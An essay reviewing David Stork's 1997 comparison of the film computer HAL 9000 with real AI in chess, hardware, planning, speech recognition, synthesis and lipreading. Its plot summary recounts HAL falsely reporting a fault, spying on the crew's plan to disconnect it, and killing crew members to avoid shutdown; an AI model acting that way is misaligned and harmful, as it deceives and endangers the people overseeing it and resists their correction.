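# David G. Stork's 1997 comparison of HAL 9000 with real artificial intelligence

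## The film, the book and Stork's overall verdict

Stanley Kubrick wrote the screenplay for his 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey* with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Its most memorable character is a computer, HAL 9000, which runs the spaceship Discovery on a voyage to Jupiter. In Clarke's novel of the same title, HAL starts work on 12 January 1997. To mark that date, David G. Stork, a researcher in pattern recognition, edited *HAL's Legacy* (MIT Press), a book in which scientists compared HAL with the machines they could build. His opening chapter, *The Best-Informed Dream* (1997), takes its title from a phrase a film reviewer used in 1968. In it Stork goes through HAL's abilities and judges where real computers had matched the film, passed it or fallen short. Nearly thirty years later, we can check both his judgements and the explanation he gave for them.

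### HAL in the film

*Review of HAL's Legacy* (Hubbard, 1997) describes HAL as a room-sized processor deep in the ship, with eyes, ears and a voice throughout the ship. The crew talk to HAL, and it answers in a calm, friendly tone. Its other abilities include recognising faces, reading lips, appreciating art, interpreting emotions, reasoning, piloting the ship and playing chess, according to LIMSWiki's *HAL (robot)*.

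Garfinkel (1997) retold the plot in *Happy Birthday, HAL*, written for the magazine *Wired*. The conflict begins when HAL mistakenly reports a fault in the AE-35, a unit that keeps the ship in contact with Earth. The astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole can find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a small pod to discuss disconnecting the computer, but HAL reads their lips through the window. HAL then kills Poole during a space walk, kills three hibernating crew members and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL's higher functions one by one.

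According to Stork's overview, Kubrick and Clarke consulted scientists at universities, in industry and at NASA, and paid close attention to technical details, including the design of the ship, the typefaces on its screens and the padded hats that protect the stewardesses' heads in zero gravity. Poole dies in silence because sound does not travel in a vacuum. Stork argued that the film's departures from physics are nearly always deliberate. For example, the stars behind Discovery should stand still, but in test shots that made the ship look motionless, so the filmmakers let them drift. Half the ship should also be in darkness, but they lit all of it. Stork's comparison depends on this care, since there would be little point in checking the accuracy of a film whose makers had not tried to be accurate.

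### Stork and the book

At the time, Stork was chief scientist at the California research centre of the Japanese electronics company Ricoh, where he led the group on machine learning and perception. He also held posts in electrical engineering and psychology at Stanford, according to the notice for his talk *HAL's Legacy* (January 1997). His field was pattern recognition, which means getting machines to classify signals such as sounds and images.

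Stork wrote about HAL as an admirer of the film. In an essay reposted in Climateer Investing's *Happy (belated) 25th Birthday, HAL!* (2017), he recalled seeing it as a boy on a giant Cinerama screen, said it had helped steer him into his career, and admitted that his car's licence plate read "HAL 9000". The scene in the pod gave him the idea that a computer might lipread, and he spent years trying to build one that could, so he had a system of his own to compare with HAL.

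*HAL's Legacy* has sixteen chapters, with specialists writing about most of HAL's abilities. David Kuck asks whether anyone could build hardware on HAL's scale, and Ravishankar Iyer asks whether it could be made reliable. Murray Campbell, of the IBM team behind the chess computer Deep Blue, covers chess. Joseph Olive covers speech synthesis, Ray Kurzweil speech recognition, Roger Schank language, Doug Lenat common sense, Azriel Rosenfeld vision, Rosalind Picard emotion, David Wilkins planning and Stork himself lipreading. Donald Norman writes about living with such machines, and Daniel Dennett about who is to blame when HAL kills. The book also includes interviews with Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence (AI), and Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software maker.

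The book is dated 1997, but the notice for Stork's talk puts its release in October 1996. Publishers Weekly's *Dave, My Mind is Going* (1996) reported in early December that MIT Press had already launched a web edition. According to The Irish Times' *Happy birthday, HAL* (1997), that edition included eight of the chapters in full. The timing matters particularly for chess, because Stork wrote before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997.

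### Film, forecast and machine

Comparing HAL with the computers of 1997 shows how far real AI was from the film's version, but not how well researchers of the 1960s had judged their own field. The two comparisons can give opposite results, as they do for chess. HAL beats an astronaut at chess in the film, and by 1997 computers could beat almost anyone alive, so reality had overtaken the film. But Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, records that Herbert Simon, another of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Measured against that forecast, computer chess was about thirty years late.

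The best-known forecast of the period is also the least reliable. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser found reports of a written rebuttal from the time, and in his interview in *HAL's Legacy* Minsky called the quotation "made up". The article is suspect for other reasons too. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said that nobody had demonstrated anything to Darrach during his visits. The Los Angeles Times' *2001 Is Near, but 'Hal' Is Not* (1997) still repeated the quotation days before HAL's birthday without mentioning the dispute, although Minsky's denial was already in print.

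Minsky told Stork that his real view had been closer to a quip by John McCarthy, who also helped to found the field, that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years". Minsky may have misremembered in his own favour, since his earliest endorsement of the quip that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981. But in 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation of twenty-five to thirty years would have ended between 1992, the year of HAL's birth in the film, and 1997, the year given in the novel. The mathematician I. J. Good went further in 1965 and thought it more likely than not that a machine far beyond any human intellect would exist by the end of the century.

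A 1972 survey went beyond these enthusiasts and asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would show adult human intelligence. In Muehlhauser's summary, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The year 2001 falls early in the 20-to-50-year range, so HAL was an optimistic guess by the field's standards, though many people in the field guessed the same or sooner.

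It is harder to say how closely the film followed such opinion. Minsky advised Kubrick on the set, and Stork later wrote that nobody but Kubrick and Clarke had more influence on the film's vision of computing. Minsky himself described a smaller role. He told Web of Stories that he knew little about HAL except that the film would have an intelligent machine in it, and that Kubrick would not tell him the plot.

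Clarke preferred the word "visions" to "predictions", and he had doubts about some of what HAL does. He was not sure that natural-sounding speech would arrive by 2001. Garfinkel reported that Clarke found the lipreading scene implausible and that Kubrick insisted on it for dramatic effect. Computers' failure to match HAL at lipreading therefore reflects Kubrick's dramatic choice more than a mistaken forecast. Stork did not always distinguish the filmmakers from the researchers. In *HAL's abilities sometimes exceed computer reality*, he told Wurth, "They were optimistic, or the field was much harder than we expected."

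### HAL's birthday as an example of the method

Stork used HAL's date of birth to show what technical analysis can add to film criticism. HAL becomes operational in 1997 in the novel but in 1992 in the film. A conventional critic, he suggested, might say that Kubrick gave HAL a longer life to make its death more moving. Stork thought the earlier date implausible, because nobody would send a nine-year-old computer on the most demanding mission in history. Nor would HAL need the extra years, since its software could be copied onto a 1997 machine in a few days. He concluded more broadly that Kubrick and Clarke, like nearly everyone in the 1960s, had not grasped that software is general-purpose, endlessly changeable and separable from the hardware it runs on. The same misunderstanding would also explain why the pods have rows of buttons instead of one good screen, and why a bulky camera's shutter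 clicks.

The buttons make a good case, but the birthday makes a weaker one. Spacecraft often fly with computers that are many years old, because engineers trust parts with a long record. And if software can be separated from hardware, a HAL that began work in 1992 could have moved to a new machine every year until launch. HAL might also have used those years to learn, since it mentions an instructor who taught it to sing, and Stork himself put great weight on learning.

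The date may have no intended meaning. The Los Angeles Times attributed the film's date of 1992 to an apparent misreading of the script, while according to LIMSWiki, earlier screenplays gave 1991. Stork's reasoning is better at showing that a detail is odd by the standards of 1997 than at explaining why it is there.

Reviewers of *HAL's Legacy* disagreed about using HAL and *2001* as the basis for a book on AI. Yee (1997) thought the film a respectable starting point, whereas writing about the physics of *Star Trek* had to be tongue in cheek. He thought the film's errors about HAL reflected the field's failed predictions more than the filmmakers' own. Hubbard, a linguist at Stanford, credited HAL with giving experts from neighbouring fields a "clear and compelling common frame of reference". Pham, in *Dave, Stop, I'm Afraid*, a review for the Silicon Valley weekly *Metro*, thought HAL and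 the film were useful for an occasional digression, but that as the book's central ideas "they hamper the issues". He found it embarrassing how little some contributors had to say about the film, whereas Yee had found their connections to it "substantial". The Irish Times reviewer enjoyed the book but complained that it played down the film's politics.

Pham's objection applies less to Stork's own chapter, which refers to the film throughout. A bigger difficulty in scoring real AI against HAL is that the film doesn't specify how capable HAL is. The chess game lasts about thirty seconds on screen and shows only that HAL can beat Poole, so it is easy to surpass the chess ability HAL demonstrates. HAL's conversation is harder to surpass because the film shows no limit to it.

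### The verdict in 1997 and again in 2001

Stork concluded that HAL did not exist and that no miracle of funding or insight would produce its equal by 2001. He ranked AI among the hardest problems in science, alongside going to the Moon and explaining life. Yet he reported a general consensus among the contributors that nothing in principle stands in the way, neither exotic physics nor a mystical life force. Kirkus Reviews (1996) said that HAL would not be possible by 2001, "if ever", a gloomier view than any Stork reached. He told the Los Angeles Times, "We know it's going to come." The overview gives no date, though Stork expected the problems of meaning, common sense and world knowledge to occupy scientists for many decades.

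Stork later confirmed in a KQED radio commentary that, as predicted, no computer had come near HAL's intelligence by 2001. In *HAL Isn't Here?*, a talk at a birthday gathering in Illinois, Wolfram (1997) said he thought HAL's absence was "basically just an accident" that could have turned out differently, though most people would say that Kubrick and Clarke had been too optimistic.

Stork assessed the separate abilities in two lists. Near the end of the overview, he named those in which reality had met or surpassed the film and those in which it fell far short. He wrote a longer list for his talks in 2001, which appears in the same words in the Computer History Museum's *The HAL 9000 Computer and the Vision of 2001* (2001) and in the abstract of his keynote to the 2001 Winter Simulation Conference.

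| Ability | 1997 overview | 2001 list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | met or surpassed | surpassed |
| Hardware | met or surpassed | surpassed |
| Graphics | not in the tally | surpassed |
| Speech | met or surpassed | far short |
| Planning | met or surpassed | far short |
| Language | far short | far short |
| Common sense | far short | far short |
| Vision | not in the tally | far short |
| Lipreading | not in the tally | far short |

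The 2001 list also includes the trend toward smaller computers, which the film missed entirely. The film has no laptops or pocket computers, and HAL is as large as a school bus.

The 1997 tally counts speech and planning among computers' successes and the 2001 list counts them among the shortfalls, although machines had not got worse at either in those four years. The body of the 1997 overview already rates both as poor. Speech synthesisers could manage single words but not the stress and intonation of a sentence, and on planning Stork wrote that HAL "was not particularly good at it, and neither are current computer systems". Perhaps he meant that a weak planner is easy to equal, and that "speech" covered only the early steps of turning sound into text. But the sentence that credits computers with speech and planning also attributes their successes to tasks that people can define narrowly,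 and he may have sorted some abilities to fit that explanation. The 2001 list is the better guide to what he thought about these two abilities, since it agrees with the detail of his 1997 chapter.

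## Hardware, chess and planning

Hardware and chess are the only abilities that Stork counted as successes in both 1997 and 2001.

### Hardware

Stork was confident about hardware because of Moore's law, which is based on the engineer Gordon Moore's observation in the mid-1960s that the number of components on a chip was growing at a steady rate. In his chapter of *HAL's Legacy*, Ray Kurzweil puts the rate at a doubling of speed and density every eighteen months. At that rate, capacity doubles fourteen times in 21 years and grows by a factor of about 16,000, which matches the increase Kurzweil reported since about 1976 in how much computer memory the same money could buy.

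According to Stork's overview, David Kuck, who wrote the chapter on supercomputer design, thought this trend would soon let engineers build a machine of HAL's size and power. That is a weaker claim than the "met or surpassed" in Stork's tally. The film doesn't specify how powerful HAL is, and Kurzweil, who used the human brain as his measure, reached a different answer. He estimated that the brain performs about twenty million billion calculations a second, ten million times as many as the best dedicated machines of the time could simulate. He concluded that computers would not be powerful enough for a HAL in either 1997 or 2001, and expected to wait until around 2020. That date assumed that highly parallel machines would double in power every nine months. If they doubled every eighteen months, a ten-million-fold increase would take about 35 years. Stork's verdict on hardware is therefore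 safer as a claim that engineers could build a very large computer than as a claim that it would be powerful enough for a mind.

HAL's hardware would also have to keep working for years without access to a repair shop. HAL claims to be incapable of error, but *Understanding Fault Tolerance and Reliability* (1997) describes a system that never fails as impossible in practice, because builders have limited resources. Engineers aim instead for fault tolerance, meaning that the system keeps giving correct results after a part breaks. Iyer, Patel and colleagues (1991) recalled in an overview of the field that John von Neumann had studied how to make reliable computers from unreliable components. One simple method is to run the same calculation on three units and take a majority vote. If each unit has a one in a hundred chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that two or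 more fail is about three in ten thousand. Nelson's review of hardware methods also covers confining a fault, reconfiguring the system around it and recovering afterwards.

According to Stork, Ravishankar Iyer's chapter in *HAL's Legacy* showed how such methods could keep a machine as large as HAL running through a long space mission. But they work better for hardware than for software. Three copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so they can all give the same wrong answer, and voting won't catch it. Iyer and colleagues discuss how engineers can have different teams write different versions, or save a program's state at intervals so that it can restart from an earlier point. But separate teams can still misunderstand a problem in the same way.

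HAL's breakdown looks more like a software failure. In *2010*, Clarke's sequel, HAL's creator traces it to contradictory orders, which extra processors would not have fixed. The film does include some redundancy, since a twin computer on Earth disagrees with HAL about the AE-35. But the disagreement doesn't show which computer is wrong, and HAL blames human error. Stork called software reliability an "imposing, but not insurmountable, barrier".

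Moore's law also helps to explain what the film missed. As components shrink, engineers can build more powerful computers or smaller, cheaper ones, and Kubrick and Clarke considered only the more powerful ones. Stork summarized their view as "bigger is better". In the film, Bowman and Poole take notes with pen and paper on clipboards, whereas real computers, Stork told Wurth, were going into wristwatches and hotel doorknobs. The film also leaves out computer networks, though Stork was unsure how they would have fitted into the story.

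The pods' many buttons reflect the filmmakers' failure to see software as general-purpose and separable from the machine. By the 1990s, airliners and fighter jets had screens that could replace mechanical buttons and show different information at different times. Wolfram noticed that the code on HAL's displays resembles BASIC or Fortran, which were popular when Kubrick made the film. Stork didn't blame the filmmakers, because they were working well before the Macintosh. Still, a tally of HAL's abilities leaves out whatever the filmmakers didn't imagine, so it understates how far real hardware had moved beyond the film's.

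### How a chess program searches

In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, recommended chess as a problem for machines because its rules and goal are sharply defined. His approach used minimax, a method from the game theorists John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The program needs an evaluation function, which gives each position a number that is positive if White is better off and negative if Black is. White then chooses the move that leads to the highest score, assuming Black will make the reply that leads to the lowest.

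Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each:

| White's move | Black's reply | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | first | +3 |
| A | second | +5 |
| B | first | −2 |
| B | second | +9 |

Black's best reply gives +3 after A and −2 after B, so White plays A. The +9 doesn't affect the choice, because White would get it only if Black blundered.

Alpha-beta search gives the same answer with less work. After scoring A at +3, the program scores the first reply to B at −2. B can't be worth more than that, so the program rejects B without scoring the second reply. The saving depends on search order, because a program that began with B would have to score all four positions.

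In chess, White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which gives 400 positions after one move each. Murray Campbell, in his chapter on HAL's chess, put the number at more than twenty thousand after two moves each and in the trillions after five. Alpha-beta search cuts the number of positions to examine from trillions to millions. A program still can't search to the end of most games, so it stops after several moves and relies on the evaluation function.

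Programmers understood these methods in the 1960s, but the best program of 1968 was only as strong as an average tournament player. Most researchers probably expected a good program to play as people do, using explicit reasoning and a large store of patterns. Campbell dated the real progress to 1973, when David Slate and Larry Atkin wrote a brute-force program called Chess 4.0. As it approached master level, each fivefold increase in computer speed added about 200 points to its rating. At the pace of Moore's law, a fivefold increase takes about three and a half years, so chess programs could keep improving without new ideas about chess.

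### HAL's game with Frank Poole

Campbell traced the film's chess game to one played by two undistinguished players in Hamburg in 1913, although chess references now give the year as 1910. Kubrick, a former chess hustler, had picked a game so obscure that it wasn't among the 600,000 in Deep Blue's database. Campbell used the full record to work out how HAL plays.

Early on, HAL makes a move that seems less than the best but sets a trap. Poole falls for it by making the obvious but losing reply, capturing a rook with his queen. In the example above, this is like White playing B in the hope of getting +9. A minimax program wouldn't do that, because it evaluates each move by the opponent's best reply. Campbell inferred that HAL knows how well Poole plays and takes advantage of it.

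HAL's thirteenth move wins, but Deep Blue would have found a way to checkmate one move sooner. Perhaps HAL can't calculate as deeply, or perhaps it stops searching once it finds a good enough move, as people often do. At the end, HAL correctly guesses that Poole has overlooked a queen sacrifice, and shows him only the most interesting way to lose. Poole could have refused the queen and lasted slightly longer. Campbell took this as evidence that HAL plays like a human and understands how humans think.

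HAL also misnames a move, announcing "Queen to Bishop three" instead of "Queen to Bishop six". In the notation HAL uses, players count the rows from their own side of the board, but HAL, playing Black, counts from White's. Poole doesn't notice and resigns at once. Grandmaster Larry Evans had pointed out the mistake before Campbell did. It could be an early hint that HAL makes mistakes, or just an error in the script, and Campbell thought only Kubrick could say which.

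I think the chess record is weaker evidence about HAL than Campbell suggests.

He acknowledged that a human style was almost inevitable because both players in the original game were human. The film picks up the game only at Poole's fourteenth move, so viewers never see HAL set the trap. The trap is also among the eleven moves that Campbell says follow standard opening theory, so a program with a library of openings could play it without any information about its opponent. Clarke's novel gives better support, because there HAL's programmers have set it to win only half its games to protect the crew's morale.

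Campbell had direct knowledge of Deep Blue, which he had helped to build. In February 1996 it examined nearly 100 million positions a second and searched critical lines more deeply than others. But it had no general way to recognise a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out forever, and Kasparov used one to draw a game. Kasparov later showed the team a position in which he was certain that Black would eventually give checkmate, though he couldn't say in how many moves. A person can reason about what must happen eventually, but Deep Blue could search only a limited number of moves, and after several minutes it hadn't found the mate.

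The difference in style between human and computer play is often hard to see. Kasparov sometimes mistook the moves of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, for a grandmaster's when his computer adviser showed him unlabelled games. But Campbell held that winning by brute-force search is not a sign of intelligence. On his account, computers had surpassed the strength HAL shows at chess but did not play the way HAL does.

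### Deep Blue and Stork's forecast

Stork wrote that the world's best chess player would soon be a computer, "perhaps even by the year 2001". He was more cautious with Wurth, predicting that by 2001 computers would probably beat all but two or three of the top players. When he wrote, Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, the first of their February 1996 match. It lost that match 4–2, according to IBM's company history *Deep Blue*. It won the May 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5. Some press reports of the time confuse the two events, and Campbell complained that after the 1996 win many people assumed the chess problem was solved.

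Before the 1997 match, most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four of the six points, according to Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. Campbell, a member of the Deep Blue team, recalled in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that he had thought a draw most likely. His team had roughly doubled the machine's speed and, with help from grandmasters, added chess knowledge to its chips. In *Deep Blue* (2001), Campbell, Hoane and Hsu credited the win to a complex evaluation function as well as the search hardware.

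The second game showed the strength and limits of search. Deep Blue passed up an immediate gain for a quieter bishop move, and Kasparov found the choice so human that he suggested people had intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat explained that the program had spent about fifteen minutes on the move, five times its usual allowance, and its search had found the drawback of the more obvious choice. Later in the game, Deep Blue gave Kasparov a chance to force a draw because the drawing line ran slightly beyond the depth of its search. Kasparov also missed the draw and resigned.

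Stork's forecast therefore came true early if a match victory is enough. Whether Deep Blue was the world's best player is less certain. Kasparov lost the last game after a well-known opening blunder, and IBM refused another match. Three matches between leading players and computers in 2002 and 2003 ended in draws, and computers won decisively only in 2005 and 2006. Campbell had written that strong players would have a chance until computers could reason, but faster search and better evaluation were enough to beat them. In 2026 a chess program on a mobile phone can beat the strongest human players.

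### Planning

HAL's plans in the film include testing the AE-35, navigating the ship and killing the crew. In the chapter on planning, David Wilkins explained that planning involves finding subgoals, anticipating obstacles and retracing steps. He illustrated the difficulty with a simplified world of stacked blocks, long a standard test for planning programs.

In the version used in *Planning*, a set of university lecture slides, a robot hand can hold one block at a time, and each block can have only one other block directly on top of it. Blocks A, B and C start on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, which gives the planner two subgoals. If it starts by putting A on B, the hand can't then lift B onto C, because A is on top of B. The planner must backtrack, dropping that first step and trying another. If it puts B on C first and then A on B, it needs only two moves.

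A small change makes the problem harder. Suppose C starts on top of A, with B beside them. If the planner completes "A on B" first, it must later take A off to move B. If it completes "B on C" first, it leaves A under both other blocks. It has to switch between the two subgoals, moving C to the table, then B onto C, and then A onto B. The number of possible arrangements also grows fast, from 13 with three blocks to nearly 59 million with ten.

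A person avoids most of this trouble by clearing the blocks and building the tower from the bottom up. Wilkins and desJardins (2001), in *A Call for Knowledge-Based Planning*, argued for giving programs this kind of domain knowledge, and human help where necessary. Wilkins (1990), in *Can AI Planners Solve Practical Problems?*, wrote that he knew of no earlier planning system that had made a significant difference to a practical problem, though his own, SIPE-2, was beginning to tackle some.

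This record fits Stork's low opinion of the planning programs of 1997, but not his tally, which counts planning as a success. It also weakens his explanation, because the blocks world is as well specified as chess, with a few rules and an exact goal, yet Stork himself reported that even its apparently simple problems were difficult. The view that HAL plans poorly is easier to defend, since its plan to kill the crew fails because it doesn't prevent Bowman from using the emergency airlock.

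Machines plan far better in 2026 than in 1997. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks they can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills used in AI research and development, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months, and the update found some abilities still improving exponentially. The measure covers more than planning, but an AI agent can hardly finish a long programming task without dividing up the work and recovering from failed attempts.

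METR designs these tasks to be self-contained and well specified, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, whereas real work often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, as Newsroom America also reported. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections on METR's scale with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI had recorded in its own work and 41 times Google's.

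## Speech, lipreading and vision

Unlike a chess program, which is given an exact description of the board, a machine that listens or looks starts from measurements of air pressure or brightness and has to work out what produced them. This task is pattern recognition, Stork's own field. In his overview he wrote that researchers seemed to understand its central principles but found them extremely difficult to apply.

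### Speech recognition

HAL follows the astronauts' ordinary conversation. They don't pause between words or keep to a list of commands.

Ray Kurzweil, whose company sold speech recognisers, explained in his chapter how the machines of 1997 worked. They measured the strength of the sound in several frequency bands, divided the result into short slices, and compared the slices with stored examples. A broad band of noise might be the rushing air of the "h" in "HAL", and two or three strong frequencies in a certain ratio might be the vowel. Some programs then assembled the slices into phonemes, the roughly forty distinct sounds of English, and matched strings of phonemes to words. Others used statistical models of whole words.

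Stork thought researchers had made good progress on the early steps of speech recognition, which turn sound into phonemes. Turning phonemes into words is harder. Kurzweil estimated that speakers slur or leave out at least a quarter of the sounds they should make, and in continuous speech a program must also find where each word begins and ends. A vocabulary of 60,000 words allows 3.6 billion two-word sequences and 216 trillion three-word sequences. No program can test them all, so it needs information about which are likely.

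Even a listener who identified every phoneme correctly would need context to choose between "their", "they're" and "there", which sound the same. Stork used these words to illustrate a problem that researchers were "still far from solving", but they may be one of the easier cases. In Kurzweil's example from the film, Poole ends a question about past computer errors with "has there?" "Their" would need a noun after it, but the sentence ends, so "there" is the only reasonable choice. Kurzweil wrote that recognisers of 1997 would get this right in the same way. Garfinkel reported that commercial programs also used elementary grammar to tell "write" from "right".

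A harder problem arises when Poole asks whether there has never been any instance "at all" of a computer error, because grammar alone would allow "All" to be the name of a place, as in "at IBM". Listeners rule this out because they know there is no such place. People depend on this kind of knowledge more than they realise. Kurzweil once walked into a colleague's office and said "Pod 3BA", and the colleague couldn't repeat it. Viewers of the film understand the same phrase easily because Bowman says it while asking HAL to prepare a pod.

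Kurzweil tested his company's commercial program, Kurzweil VOICE for Windows, on the film's soundtrack. The program had a 40,000-word vocabulary but needed a short pause after each word or brief phrase. He played it four of Bowman's replies from the scene in which HAL asks to see Bowman's sketches: "Oh, not too bad", "Sure", another "Sure" and "No, not at all". It recognised all four. It also recognised Bowman saying "HAL" five times, in an increasingly plaintive voice, after HAL has turned against him. Kurzweil wrote that, apart from the need for pauses, "we've already created HAL!"

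The test is too small to support that conclusion. The nine recordings contained only four different words or phrases, and Kurzweil had trained the program on the two longest, though not on Bowman's voice. Bowman speaks seven times in the sketching scene, but Kurzweil left out three of his lines, including "How you doing, HAL?" and a mumbled "Hm hmm". The five versions of "HAL" are better evidence, since they differ a good deal in tone and pronunciation.

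Kurzweil called the need for pauses "no minor exception". HAL has a large vocabulary, handles continuous speech and needs no training on a new speaker's voice. By Kurzweil's account, a buyer in 1991 could have any one of these abilities, and a buyer in 1997 any two. Laboratories funded by ARPA, the American defence research agency, had combined all three and reported getting about 97% of words right, or one mistake every 33 words or so. But they had restricted the task to business English, and their systems ran much slower than real time on powerful workstations.

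Speech recognition had long relied on such restrictions. In a 1970s ARPA project, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system achieved a 5% error rate on a vocabulary of 1,011 words, partly because its builders limited the order in which words could appear. Recognising words also did not mean understanding them. Kurzweil's company was adding spoken commands for editing documents, but he expected the program to answer "Open the pod bay doors" with "Command not understood".

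The forecasts for 2001 differed widely. Garfinkel called voice recognition "a hard but largely solved problem" and expected it to reach HAL's level by then. His main sources were Kurzweil and Janet Baker, president of the rival Dragon Systems. Both said they had continuous recognisers in their laboratories, but neither company would demonstrate one to him. Kurzweil was more careful in his chapter, where he predicted that a machine of 2001 could transcribe the film from its soundtrack, but with far more errors than HAL would make. Stork thought recognition would "always be limited" by the problems of meaning, common sense and world knowledge.

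Dragon started selling a continuous dictation program later in 1997, so the companies were right that the pauses would soon go. But in 2001 users still had to train such programs on their own voices and speak into a good microphone. Garfinkel's estimate was too early, and in his 2001 list Stork still judged speech to be far short of HAL's. In 2026 an ordinary phone can transcribe continuous speech from a stranger on almost any subject, and it usually chooses the right homonym, though noise and overlapping voices still cause errors. Stork was right that recognition depends on context, but he wrongly expected that limit to last for many decades, because recognisers learned much of this context from large collections of speech and text.

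### Speech synthesis

The actor Douglas Rain voiced HAL, so comparing computer speech with HAL's means comparing it with a trained human speaker's. Stork told Wurth that HAL had a "beautiful, silky voice with just the right amount of emotion", whereas most computer speech sounded halting and artificial.

HAL's singing was based on a real computer demonstration. Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory, had shown an electronic speaking device at the 1939 World's Fair. In 1962 John Kelly used an IBM 704 computer at Bell Labs to synthesise the song "Bicycle Built for Two", with an accompaniment by Max Mathews. Clarke saw the demonstration while visiting a friend at the laboratory, and later had HAL sing the song as Bowman disconnects the computer.

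Joseph Olive, who wrote the book's chapter on synthesis, led the text-to-speech work at Bell Labs. In the 1970s he worked on concatenative synthesis, which builds speech by joining short recorded pieces. Stork drew on Olive's chapter for his view that synthesisers could manage single words but not whole sentences.

Sentences are harder because the best way to say a word depends on why the speaker is saying it. Suppose a program has to read out "Dave repaired the antenna". The stress belongs on "Dave" if someone has asked who repaired it, but on "antenna" if someone has asked what Dave repaired. The written words are the same in both cases, so a program that has only their pronunciations has no basis for choosing which one to stress. The wrong choice makes the sentence sound odd even when every word is clear.

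Stork concluded that a convincing artificial speaker would have to understand what it was saying, which he called "an extremely hard and unsolved problem". According to Hubbard, Olive also counted understanding among the remaining problems. But Hubbard thought these problems were largely incremental, and that the best synthesisers were steadily getting closer to sounding like a native speaker.

Liberman (1994), in *Voice Communication Between Humans and Machines*, judged synthetic speech highly intelligible but not yet natural enough for the wide use it would eventually have. Researchers had recently improved speech recognition by adjusting large systems to do better on formal measures of performance, and Liberman expected the same approach to improve synthesis.

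Later progress fits Liberman's expectation better than Stork's. By 2026, programs trained on large collections of recorded speech can read whole paragraphs with natural rhythm and intonation, and in short recordings listeners often mistake a synthetic voice for a real one. People still dispute whether such programs understand anything, but engineers made them sound convincing without settling that question. Clarke's doubt about natural-sounding speech by 2001 was justified, but Stork's belief that such speech required understanding looks mistaken, at least for reading a text aloud.

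### Lipreading

HAL reads the astronauts' lips without sound. Stork's research had the more modest aim of using the sight of a speaker's face to help a machine that also had the sound of the voice. He preferred the term speechreading, which covers both tasks.

Seeing the speaker helps because syllables that are hard to tell apart by ear tend to look different. For example, the lips close for "mi" but not for "ni". Conversely, "bi" and "pi" look almost the same, but a listener can tell them apart by how soon the vocal folds start to vibrate.

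*Lipreading by neural networks*, by Wolff, Prasad and colleagues, described a system that Stork's group built in the early 1990s. A camera recorded the speaker at thirty frames a second. The software located the eyes and mouth, then took seventeen measurements around the mouth, including the distance between the lips, the distance between the corners and changes in brightness. One neural network, a program that learns from examples, used these measurements to estimate the probability of each syllable. A second network did the same from the sound. The system then multiplied the two probabilities for each syllable and rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

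Suppose someone says "ba". In the group's tests, the sound network tended to confuse "ba" with "da", and the video network tended to confuse it with "ma". With invented but plausible numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Syllable | Sound alone | Video alone | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ba | 45% | 45% | 69% |
| da | 45% | 10% | 15% |
| ma | 10% | 45% | 15% |

Neither network's output is enough to identify the syllable, but "ba" is the only one that both rate as likely. The method also works when one signal is bad. If the room is too dark for the camera, the video network should rate every syllable as equally likely, and multiplying by equal numbers leaves the sound network's answer unchanged. The method is the best possible only if the two signals are independent once the syllable is fixed, which seemed to be true of the group's recordings.

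The researchers tested the system on ten speakers and five syllables, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The system identified 54% of the syllables correctly from video alone, 64% from sound alone and 72% from both together. This improvement comes from a small test. The description implies about fifty test recordings, in which case adding video to sound gained four correct answers.

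The gain was much larger in noise. Wolff, Levine and Stork (1992), in *Neural network lipreading system for improved speech recognition*, reported that loud background noise reduced recognition from sound alone to 43%, and that adding video raised it to 75%, removing more than half the errors. Stork put the usual reduction in errors at 10% to 50% in his chapter of *HAL's Legacy*, according to Hubbard's summary.

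Stork also wrote that the best speechreading systems worked "not at all like humans", though his own papers describe some similarities. When the researchers gave the 1992 system conflicting sights and sounds, it responded much as people do in the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker mouth one syllable changes how a person hears another. The later paper cited experiments by the psychologist Dominic Massaro and colleagues, in which multiplying the probabilities for sight and sound accurately predicted people's answers. Stork may have meant how his programs measured the mouth, which has no obvious human counterpart.

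None of this came close to the scene in the pod. HAL has no sound and must follow an unrestricted conversation between two men it sees through a window. Stork told Wurth that his group had the world's best computer lipreading system and that it was not as good as HAL. He had also asked a professional lipreader to read the scene, and she couldn't. She was only one person, but her failure suggests that HAL's lipreading is beyond many skilled humans as well as the machines of 1997. HAL does have the advantage of knowing what the men are likely to discuss, since they have just begun to doubt HAL.

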